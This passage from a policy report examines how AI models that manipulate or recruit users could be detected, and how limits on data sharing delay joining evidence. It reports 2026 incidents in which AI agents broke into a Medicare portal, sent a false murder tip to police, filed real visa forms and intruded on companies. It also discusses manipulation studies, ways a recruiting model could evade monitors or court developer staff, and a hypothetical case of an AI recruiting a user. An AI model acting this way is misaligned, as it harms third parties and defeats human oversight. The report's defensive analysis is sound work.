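Anthropic's study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), came closer to the question. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for cases in which Claude might leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. A small model discarded conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A privacy tool then grouped and summarised similar cases so that the researchers didn't have to read individual conversations.

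| What Claude might distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These figures describe potential harm. The researchers found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. They regard both as minimums, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

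The ratings are somewhat rough. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but by that measure a rating of "moderate" agrees with one of "severe".

The conversations gave little sign that Claude was following a plan. Users usually asked it what to do or write and accepted the answer with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that people gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude was not pushing them in a particular direction. This is fairly good news about the Claude models of late 2025.

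However, the study was poorly suited to finding a model that recruits people. To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one user for weeks. Their first filter might well have discarded a coding session in which a model slipped in a request to run something harmful, which is close to what AISI's misbehaving agent tried in July. The judge was also a Claude model, so its judgments would be unreliable if Claude models shared a hidden aim.

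A sample of this size could also miss a small recruitment effort. Suppose a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a round number that Sharma and colleagues use, and its model is trying to win over fifty users who each talk to it once a day. A random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 350 conversations with those users.

Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so it measured this trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. It can't say why the number rose, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated the moderate and severe cases more favorably than the average conversation, although ratings dropped where people seemed to regret a decision.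 Complaints are therefore a poor way to find manipulation while it is still working.

Anthropic admits that its safeguards mostly deal with individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests looking at each user's activity as a whole instead, which would be much better for detecting recruitment but also much more intrusive.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Google DeepMind tested how well a model could persuade people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics,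 including appeals to fear and false urgency. For the other half, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. The chatbot generally changed more minds than the cards did on policy and investment. On investment, it also got more people to stake part of a bonus on their choice. It was least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

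Often, telling the model to manipulate people made no significant difference to the outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with smaller changes in belief, and attacks on other groups with larger ones. An alarm that only counted manipulative phrases would therefore be a weak guide to whether they were persuading anyone.

The 8.8% is the most relevant result for misalignment, because it suggests that a model with a goal may manipulate people without being told to. But the researchers supplied the goal, so the experiments don't show whether a model would form one of its own. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the work as a simulation of misuse and cautions that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

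### AISI's experiments

AISI has run larger experiments, with nearly 100,000 participants in all. AISI researcher Gausen (2025) describes three sets of randomised trials in the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*.

| What AISI studied | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 77,000 | Frontier models shifted opinions by 12 to 16 percentage points |
| Deception | 16,000 | Models beat humans at getting secrets out of players who had a reason to tell an AI nothing |
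| Relationships | 3,500, over a month | People sought more contact with the AI while enjoying it less |

In the relationship trial, the researchers adjusted the models internally to vary how strongly they sought companionship, and also varied how much contact people had with them. Models that acted moderately eager for a relationship produced the strongest attachment, so a monitor looking for gushing affection might miss them.

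Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training made small open models, which anyone can run privately, as persuasive as the best ones. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the published persuasion study found that persuasiveness depended mainly on how rich in facts the replies were, rather than on personalisation or the model's size. This complicates designing an alarm, because a reply full of relevant facts also looks like a helpful one.

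A shift of 12 to 16 points is large for a conversation with a machine. But AISI can't learn from it whether any model is winning people over today, because the researchers chose the topic, the model's goal and when to ask for an opinion. They also measured opinions, and agreeing with a chatbot about a policy is a much smaller step than running code for it. Gausen lists monitoring real chat logs as a separate method from trials, and AISI would need developers' logs to do that.

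### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company checks for and what it will do if it finds them. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas and leaves out persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revision as a whole.

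OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The limits and investigations are aimed at customers. Only the rules apply to the model itself, and they provide no way to tell whether it is secretly ignoring them.

OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. As of May 2026, the framework named harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It set three tiers of danger for each of hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

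That view is reasonable, because a model's influence depends on who the user is and how long they talk, and a test before release can't reproduce months of conversation. But OpenAI's main examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference, in which a person uses the model to sway the public. Monitoring built for those cases would target the people using the model rather than a model that is itself winning people over.

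OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026 because one of its models had come close to a critical threshold for hacking, not because of persuasion (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its framework in September 2025. The threshold applies to models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, causing severe harm. In March 2026 King still described it as exploratory.

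Google's approach at least requires someone to test for manipulation. But the threshold is based on what a model can do, and a model well below that threshold could still recruit a few people who were already fond of it.

### Would fifty recruits count?

The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further than either company's original framework by naming harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It focuses mainly on attempts to sway large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Companies that sign the code promise to assess and reduce the risk, but that promise doesn't require them to report every case.

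Suppose a chatbot quietly recruits fifty users over three months. Some defend it online, some pay for rented computers, and a few run programs it has written. Nobody is hurt, and the developer finds out by chance. The main rules would probably apply as follows.

| Rule | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 in California, and similar laws in New York and Illinois from 2027 | Probably not, unless the model deceived its developer to get around controls and so raised the risk of catastrophe |
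| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably not, unless somebody's health suffered seriously or the developer accepted that the model had breached fundamental rights |
| American advice on control incidents | The case would probably fit the definition, but reporting is voluntary |

SB 53's exception for deception is the most likely route to a compulsory report, because a model that was recruiting people might well hide it from the developer. The developer could still argue that fifty enthusiasts hadn't materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

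The EU's clause on fundamental rights is harder to use. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer would first have to work out which legal obligations apply, what would infringe them and what in its own data would show an infringement. The AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

Laws of this kind are written for events with a beginning and an end. Gomez and colleagues argue that gradual manipulation is more like a "standing condition", a low level of harm that continues across a large population. They propose that developers agree on common categories, measure them continuously and report any abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. At present OpenAI counts emotional attachment and Anthropic counts distorted judgement, so nobody can combine or compare their figures.

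Common categories would clearly improve monitoring for emotional harm, but they wouldn't detect the fifty recruits. If 1.2 million people already show signs of attachment in a normal week, fifty more would go unnoticed. An alarm for recruitment would have to respond to requests for action in the model's messages.

### Research, measurement and watching

As of early December 2026, no institution appears to watch continuously for a model that cultivates, manipulates or recruits people for its own ends. AISI and Google DeepMind run controlled studies of what models can do to people. OpenAI and Anthropic have measured how real users are affected, but they have published only snapshots. Some institutions do watch continuously for related dangers, including fake accounts, customers who run influence campaigns and users who seem violent.

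OpenAI's work on violence is good evidence that developers could do more. A developer can evidently search private conversations continuously for a sign it considers important enough. The company made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and OpenAI plans to publish a report on preventing violence in early 2027.

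Some existing monitoring might happen to catch a model that was recruiting users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, promises protection against both misalignment and misuse in released models. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could detect a plan to win over users if the model wrote it down. No published account appears to list recruitment among the behaviors such monitors look for.

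The table applies the report's five questions to each candidate.

| Candidate | Holds the data? | Looks for a model recruiting people? | Must report it? | May share it? | Has the job of acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Yes, for models they run | Not specifically, as far as outsiders can tell | Seldom before harm | Only within privacy rules | For their own products |
| AISI | From its experiments | Only as an ability | No | Yes, its own findings | No, it advises |
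| Online platforms | Public posts and account records | Only through fake accounts | No specific duty | To a limited extent | On their own sites |
| Loss of Control Observatory | What users choose to post | Only if somebody notices | No | Yes, the data is public | No |
| Intelligence agencies | Rarely | Only with a foreign link | Inside government | Mostly not | Against foreign threats |
| EU AI Office | What companies send it | Through companies' risk assessments | Not applicable | Under confidentiality rules | Yes, by enforcing the AI Act |

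Every row contains at least one gap, and the watchers don't cover each other's gaps. Developers have access to the conversations but no specific duty to look for recruitment in them. The AI Office has legal powers but depends on what companies tell it. The proposed AI Influence Observatory would look for coordinated accounts, so it would probably miss private conversations even if somebody built it.

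Another candidate is OpenAI's embedded assessments, which began in November 2026. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They could ask whether anyone searches for recruitment, but they would be checking the monitoring rather than doing it themselves, and OpenAI can presumably end the arrangement.

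The most valuable people for an AI system to win over might be its developer's own staff, who can change a model's permissions or switch off its monitors. They talk to unreleased models every day, and some of them also respond to alarms. A company that relies on its employees to notice manipulation may miss it if they are the ones being manipulated.

### Arguments over a dedicated watcher

Sceptics can reasonably say that the danger looks small so far. Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016 had no detectable effect, Anthropic saw users giving up their judgement without being pushed, and the maintainer refused the code from AISI's agent despite the agent's pressure. Laboratory studies find larger effects, but mostly on opinions measured soon after a conversation.

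These are averages or single cases, and an AI system recruiting helpers doesn't need to persuade the average person. It can talk to millions of people and concentrate on the few who respond. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actual harm were much more common among users who were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. The small average effect is a good reason not to panic about elections, but we can't infer much from it about whether a model could find fifty helpers.

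A harder problem is that there is no agreement on what to look for. Friendly encouragement and patient manipulation can use the same words. A detector would also raise more false alarms than any team could investigate properly. With 100 million conversations a day, wrongly flagging one in 10,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

It would probably be better to watch for a few specific requests than for persuasion in general. A model has almost no legitimate reason to ask a user to hide a conversation from the model's developer, pay for computers it could run on, or pass messages to another user. A request to run a command is a less useful sign because coding assistants make such requests constantly. A short list of suspicious requests would miss subtle manipulation, but it would produce far fewer alarms, and developers could test it by planting fake cases among real conversations.

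The objection about privacy and free speech is the most serious. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. A government office that searched these conversations for undue influence would soon have to decide which opinions were suspiciously popular, and the Trump administration partly justified closing the Foreign Malign Influence Center by accusing it of censorship. Once a company watches conversations for one purpose, it will face pressure to use them for others. Few people will ask a company to read less after a case like one that Gomez and colleagues studied, in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user whose violent conversations its systems had flagged, and who later carried out a school shooting.

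A watcher could avoid some of this by monitoring the model instead of the user. The developer would search the model's replies for requests it is forbidden to make, then tell an outside body how many it found and in which version of the model, without sharing names or transcripts. The government would approve the list of forbidden requests and check that the search worked. Anthropic's privacy tool shows that a company can already study conversations on a large scale without its staff reading them one by one.

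That wouldn't remove the conflict entirely. A model's replies repeat much of what the user has said, and someone would eventually have to read the flagged ones. Detecting a model that slowly cultivates a user would also mean linking that person's conversations over weeks, which Sharma and colleagues avoided to protect privacy. A fair compromise might be to link them only after the model had made a forbidden request. The developer would miss the weeks of flattery while they were happening, but could still discover them before the model had recruited a fiftieth person.

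An outside check matters more for AI persuasion than for hacking, because a hacked company usually wants the attack to stop, while a user who has been won over may be very happy with the product. Leaving all the monitoring to developers would be simpler, and they have the data, but they also have a commercial interest in users who come back every day. Gomez and colleagues think developers have the least incentive of anyone to report what they see.

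## How limits on data sharing delay joining the evidence

A developer that caught its model recruiting users would have only part of the evidence. What the recruits did next might appear in a cloud company's billing records or a DNA supplier's orders, and someone would have to put those records together in time to act. Four incidents that became public in September and October 2026 show how long a company can take just to tell an outsider what its AI has done to them, which is a much simpler step.

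### Four late notices

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

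A month later Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had it performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company had forbidden it to log in or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). An Anthropic model also filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy, but found the real form when the copy failed to load (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

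Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. A fictional target in the exercise had the same name as a real company, as Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to the affected party | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
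| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Three companies (Google) | May | By late July | Date not public | 18 September |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates for the police tip, and Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) gives those for the visa forms. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach himself at the United Nations.

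Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, a phrase that combines two failures, slow detection and slow reporting. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and nine more to tell the police. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. Anthropic took roughly four to five months to notice the visa form from May, then told the State Department within about ten days. In all three cases, most of the delay came before the company noticed the incident.

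The delay in Google's case is harder to divide into stages. Irregular says it had notified the developers concerned by late July, and Google says it contacted the three companies but doesn't say when. The public didn't learn of the intrusions for nearly two more months, and Fischer and Presta note that Google confirmed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Recipients also lost some time. OpenAI emailed a description of a "security vulnerability" to a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, but staff first saw it in a daily sweep on Friday afternoon. They confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose staff were probably best placed to understand what it meant. In Philadelphia,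 a filter had marked the tip as spam, which kept it from misleading detectives but also meant nobody had reason to ask who had sent it.

Published reports don't always help outsiders connect one incident with another. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic left the affected organisations' names out of its October report because some of them had asked it to. Irregular told Sabin that the Gemini intrusions came from the same security problems as similar incidents with other developers' models. Irregular, a small testing firm, could therefore see a pattern across several of the world's largest AI companies, while the public learned of the incidents one company at a time.

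### Why companies and agencies hold back

In all four cases the agents were the companies' own, so no customer's privacy was at stake and no obvious law prevented the companies from telling the victim. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the handling of the Medicare breach, and Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI admitted it should have shared early findings before it had finished investigating. Telling the victims took nine to 29 days even with little legal interference. A developer that wants to warn a cloud company, a DNA supplier or the police about one of its users must also consider that user's privacy and any legal limits on sharing the data.

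The American Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store other people's messages from disclosing the contents to anyone. They also may not give the government a customer's records, such as a name or payment details, without a subpoena or court order, though they may give those records to another private company. So a developer might be able to tell a cloud company, but not the FBI, who a suspicious user is. An exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury presumably covers OpenAI's referrals to police over violence, but it is unlikely to cover a user who rents computers because a chatbot suggested it.

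Congress wrote the act decades before chatbots existed, and whether it covers them is debatable. When someone talks to a developer's model, the developer isn't carrying a message to a third person. It could therefore claim to be the intended recipient, and a recipient is allowed to share the messages it receives. Few companies will want to test this argument in court.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers people's conversations as well as their names. A company may share this data if it has a legal ground, shares no more than the purpose requires, and meets further conditions before sending anything outside Europe. The GDPR recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate purposes, which makes it easier to share data about stolen cards and break-ins. Conversations are harder to share because they can include details about health, religion and politics, which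 the GDPR protects more strictly. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, so a careful company will get a written legal assessment first, and that alone could take weeks.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical signs of an attack with each other and the government, even where other laws would prevent it. It protects them from lawsuits and competition law when they do, and exempts the shared data from public-records requests. They must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. Congress let the act expire at the end of September 2025, revived it that November and later extended it only to 30 September 2026. Without another renewal, companies lose those protections after that date, though they can still share most technical data at their own risk.

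Even in force, the 2015 act would do little to help people share evidence of AI threats that work through persuasion, because it defines a threat as something that endangers a computer system or the information on it. That definition covers a rogue AI agent that breaks into a network, but not a model that talks lonely people into doing it favours.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat data was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The risk is greater when rivals act together on what they learn. If several DNA suppliers kept a shared list of customers to refuse, a rejected customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott, and the suppliers would need good evidence that each had made its own decision.

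Trade secrecy prevents the sharing of some of the most useful records. A developer's logs show how it trains and tests unreleased models, and a DNA order may reveal a drug that the customer hasn't patented. Contracts often forbid disclosure even where the law would allow it. An outside tester that works for several rival developers, as Irregular does, would normally have to keep each developer's information confidential.

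Official secrecy also limits what governments can tell companies. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign company has lost control of an AI agent but be unable to warn an American cloud company without exposing an informant. Agencies can write a version of the warning that leaves out the source, but a senior official has to approve it, and few people at a DNA supplier have the security clearance to read the original.

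Fear of liability discourages candid reports of incidents and any reports of near-misses. The fear has some basis, since an AI safety group has already sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to ABC News.

Politics hinders contact between the American government and online platforms more than the law does. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a case that accused officials of pressing platforms to remove posts, because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. The court did not ban such contact or decide how far officials may go. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal staff not to take part in anything that unconstitutionally restricts speech, and his administration then closed the units that used to warn platforms about foreign campaigns. An official may still lawfully tell a platform about a network of fake accounts, but fewer officials now have that job, and those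 who remain have good reason to be nervous about doing it.

### What moves and what stays put

These obstacles fall very unevenly on the three routes.

| Type of record | How easily it moves | What holds it back | Route it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' addresses, malicious files, software flaws | Within hours or days, often automatically | Little, if the 2015 act is in force | Cyber-led |
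| Web domains and accounts used in influence campaigns | Between some companies, case by case | Loss of government contacts | Persuasion-led, in public |
| Flagged DNA orders | To the FBI, under the November policy | Trade secrecy and fear of boycott claims, between suppliers | Weapons-led |
| Customers' names and payment details | To the government with a subpoena, seldom between companies | Privacy law and contracts | All three |
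| An agent's reasoning in a developer's own tests | When the developer chooses | Trade secrecy and fear of lawsuits | All three |
| Users' conversations with a model | Hardly at all without a warrant, consent or an emergency | Privacy law | Persuasion-led, in private |

Companies can share technical indicators easily because they contain little personal information. A malicious file has the same digital fingerprint on every machine, so one company can share the fingerprint with thousands of others without naming a customer. A conversation has no equivalent, because its meaning depends on who said what over several weeks, and removing the personal details would remove most of the evidence.

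Names matter because they usually link one company's records to another's. An internet address can connect two break-ins, but the link between a refused DNA order and an odd cloud account is likely to be a person, a street address or a bank card.

### A worked example

Suppose it is 2028, when the November screening policy will be fully in force. On 3 January some users of a developer's model start getting requests for favours from it. On 17 January one of these users opens several cloud accounts and pays for far more computing power than a private person normally needs. On 31 January a DNA company refuses an order from the same person, who can't explain what the DNA is for. The three records look alarming only when seen together, because each has an innocent explanation on its own.

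How soon could one official see all three? The four incidents of 2026 provide some of the assumptions.

- The developer notices after 63 days, midway between OpenAI's 54 and Anthropic's 72. The cloud company notices after 30 days, when it reviews a month's bills. That is a guess, because none of the incidents involved such a company. The DNA company notices immediately, because it checks orders before it ships them.

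- Telling someone takes 10 days, about as long as Anthropic took in both its cases.

- The recipient needs nine days to get the report to a person who can act on it, as in Australia. A company that receives a tip finds its own matching records within those nine days.

- Nobody refuses to share.

Each handover then takes 19 days. If the reports pass one after another, the DNA company tells the FBI, the FBI asks the cloud company, the cloud company alerts the developer, and the developer reports back to the FBI. Alternatively, each company reports to a common body as soon as it notices something.

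| | One after another | All to a common body |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company's report reaches someone who can act | 19 February | 19 February |
| Cloud company's records join it | 9 March | 6 March |
| Developer's records join them | 28 March | 25 March |
| One official has all three | 16 April | 25 March |
| Days since 3 January | 104 | 82 |

The common body saves 22 days, which is useful but less than its supporters might hope. The saving depends heavily on the assumptions, so the next table changes them one at a time and gives the total number of days for each change.

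| Changed assumption | One after another | Common body |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 82 |
| Telling takes 29 days, as with Medicare | 180 | 101 |
| Telling takes 15 days, California's ordinary limit | 124 | 87 |
| Telling takes 3 days, the limit in New York and Illinois | 76 | 75 |
| The recipient needs 1 day instead of 9 | 72 | 74 |
| The developer needs 150 days to notice, as with the first visa form | 104 | 169 |

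When reports pass along a chain, the time per handover matters most, because each extra day per handover adds four days to the total. With a common body, it adds only one day, and the developer's time to notice matters far more. Of the 82 days, 63 pass before the developer knows anything. If the developer noticed within a week, the body would have all three records after 63 days, and the cloud company would be the last to report.

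In the last row, where the developer is very slow, the common body does worse than the chain because the chain eventually brings the developer a tip, while the common body only waits. The body could reduce this delay by asking questions. By 6 March it would have two reports about the same person. If it then asked the developer, and the question and answer each took the usual 19 days, it would have everything after 101 days instead of 169.

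The most generous assumption is that nobody refuses. If the cloud company's lawyers do, the chain stops there and the FBI may never hear from the developer. A common body would still have the other two records, which is probably a better argument for it than the 22 days.

Deleting logs could do as much harm as reporting slowly. Suppose the developer keeps conversations for 30 days, a common period for business customers. When it notices the problem on 6 March, it has already deleted everything from before 5 February, including the conversations that led to the DNA order. American investigators can require a provider to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days while they apply for a court order, and the provider doesn't have to show them anything in the meantime. To save every conversation since 3 January, the request would have to arrive by 2 February, two days after the DNA company's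 refusal, but with each handover taking 19 days, it would arrive far too late.

### A sharing centre for AI

American industries have pooled warnings through information-sharing and analysis centres since the late 1990s. Banking, health care and electricity each have one. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Several leading AI developers had already agreed that spring to share information about threats and flaws through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

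A centre that serves a single industry would receive only one of the three records in the example. The cloud company's report might go to the technology industry's centre and the DNA company's report to the biotechnology industry's, and neither would look alarming on its own. To be useful against a misaligned AI, a centre would have to accept reports from all three kinds of company and employ someone to compare them. The federated monitor that Bollinger and colleagues propose could do some of this.

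The centre might not need to know every customer's name. Each company could turn the names, telephone numbers and card details on its list of suspicious cases into codes, and the centre would look for codes that appeared on more than one list. Simple codes are easy to crack, because anyone can work out the code for every possible telephone number. Cryptographers have better methods that reveal only the overlap between two lists. But no method can match a false name with a real one, so the results would depend on how well the companies check their customers' identities.

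The US already has a possible common body in the White House's Super Intelligence Force. After hearing about the visa forms, the force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues point out that it named no penalties or means of enforcement. A few days later, according to Hoefer, the force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the reporting process. The disclosure instruction covers AI developers, so a cloud company that only rents out machines could reasonably think it didn't apply.

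An order to report "immediately" also applies only from the moment a company finds out. If Anthropic had told the police on the day it discovered the false tip, they would have heard after 72 days instead of 81. A reporting order alone can do little to shorten the 72 days before the discovery.

### Safe harbours for early reports

A safe harbour is a legal promise that reporting a problem won't make things worse for the person who reports it. For example, under a confidential reporting scheme for American pilots, the aviation regulator waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of its rules if the pilot reports it within 10 days of the breach, or of when the pilot became aware of it or should have. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

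Both the 10-day deadline and the words "should have" would be worth copying. Counting from discovery, Anthropic's notice to Philadelphia would have met the deadline with a day to spare, and OpenAI's notice to Services Australia would have missed it by almost three weeks. But the words "should have" would let a regulator argue that the 10 days began earlier, because a company should have known within days that its agent had broken into a government website. That would give careless companies a reason to watch their agents more closely, which a promise tied only to actual knowledge does not.

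The main objection to safe harbours is that they may let companies off too lightly. People whom an AI has harmed have a right to sue, and they may need the company's own account to prove their case. A narrower safe harbour would stop prosecutors and plaintiffs from using the report itself, but they could still prove the same facts with logs, emails and witnesses. Companies would gain less from this, and some lawyers would still advise them not to report, but that seems acceptable because victims could still sue.

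In the example, a safe harbour that cut reporting time from 10 days to three would save seven days with a common body and 28 days in the chain. The effect would be larger for companies that otherwise wouldn't report at all, which the example leaves out.

### Agreed triggers for international escalation

Australia's experience raises the question of when one country should be told about an AI built by a company in another. OpenAI wrote to the agency whose portal its agent had entered, as a researcher might report a software flaw. No agreed rule required OpenAI to contact the Australian government at a higher level, and no rule required Services Australia to pass the news to more senior officials the same day.

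Public health has for years had rules that let officials warn others about an outbreak without first proving its cause. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government must assess a worrying outbreak within 48 hours. It must then notify the organisation within 24 hours of that assessment if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade.

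A similar test for AI could ask whether an agent acted without instructions, whether it got past a control meant to stop it, whether it affected people or systems in another country, and whether it hid what it was doing. If two yeses were enough, the Medicare breach would clearly qualify. So would the false police tip, if inventing a witness counts as hiding. This suggests the test would also need some measure of seriousness to keep out trivial cases. But criteria can also leave out serious cases, as happened when Gomez and colleagues' trial of escalation criteria dropped the alleged ricin plot.

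A well-known weakness of the health rules is that some governments have delayed reporting outbreaks or played them down because they feared the travel bans and lost trade that follow a warning. A government whose leading AI company had lost control of an agent would have similar reasons to wait, and might also want to keep the model's abilities secret from rivals. Triggers would work best if a company had to notify the affected country directly as well as its own government.

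In the example above, a trigger would have changed little until two records were joined. On 6 March, a common body could have seen that a person with odd cloud accounts had also tried to buy suspicious DNA, but it would have had no sign that an AI was involved. An international alert at that point would probably have described an ordinary suspected terrorist.

### The price in privacy

Any change that sped up joining records would also make it easier to watch people who have done nothing wrong. The person in the example is as much a victim of manipulation as a suspect. A sharing scheme could put records of that person's loneliness, spending and interest in biology in one file.

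Chance matches would be common. Suppose developers flag a million American users who seem unusually attached to a chatbot, cloud companies flag 100,000 customers for odd spending, and DNA companies flag 1,000 buyers. If the lists were unrelated, about 400 of America's roughly 250 million adults would appear on the first two by coincidence, and practically nobody would appear on all three. Real lists would overlap much more, because a biology student who rents computers and talks to a chatbot all night could easily be on all of them. A match on two lists is therefore a poor reason to question anyone, and even a match on three should only start an enquiry.

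A narrow exception to the limits on data sharing would have a legal precedent. American online companies must report the child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearinghouse, and the Stored Communications Act lets them do so. But the law doesn't require them to search for it. If the government forced a company to search private messages, courts might treat the company as a government agent, and the search could then need a warrant. A law that made developers search users' conversations for signs of recruitment might fail for the same reason. Requiring them to monitor their own models' output for requests to people would be easier to defend, though a court could still object if the results directly identified users.

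Existing rules for sharing information about attacks suggest limits for a scheme that joined records. Companies would send coded identities and a short reason for concern, but would keep the conversations. The centre would delete any record that hadn't matched another within, say, 90 days. Investigators would need a warrant to read a conversation, except in an emergency. These limits would add some delay, but not much compared with the 63 days the developer takes to notice.

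Who runs the centre matters as much as its rules. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is also the White House's AI czar, and a Pentagon official is designing the reporting process. People who would let an independent safety body hold a list of lonely chatbot users might well refuse to let intelligence agencies or the military hold it. Companies would probably also send more reports to a centre outside the intelligence agencies, because their customers in Europe and elsewhere would ask where the data was going.
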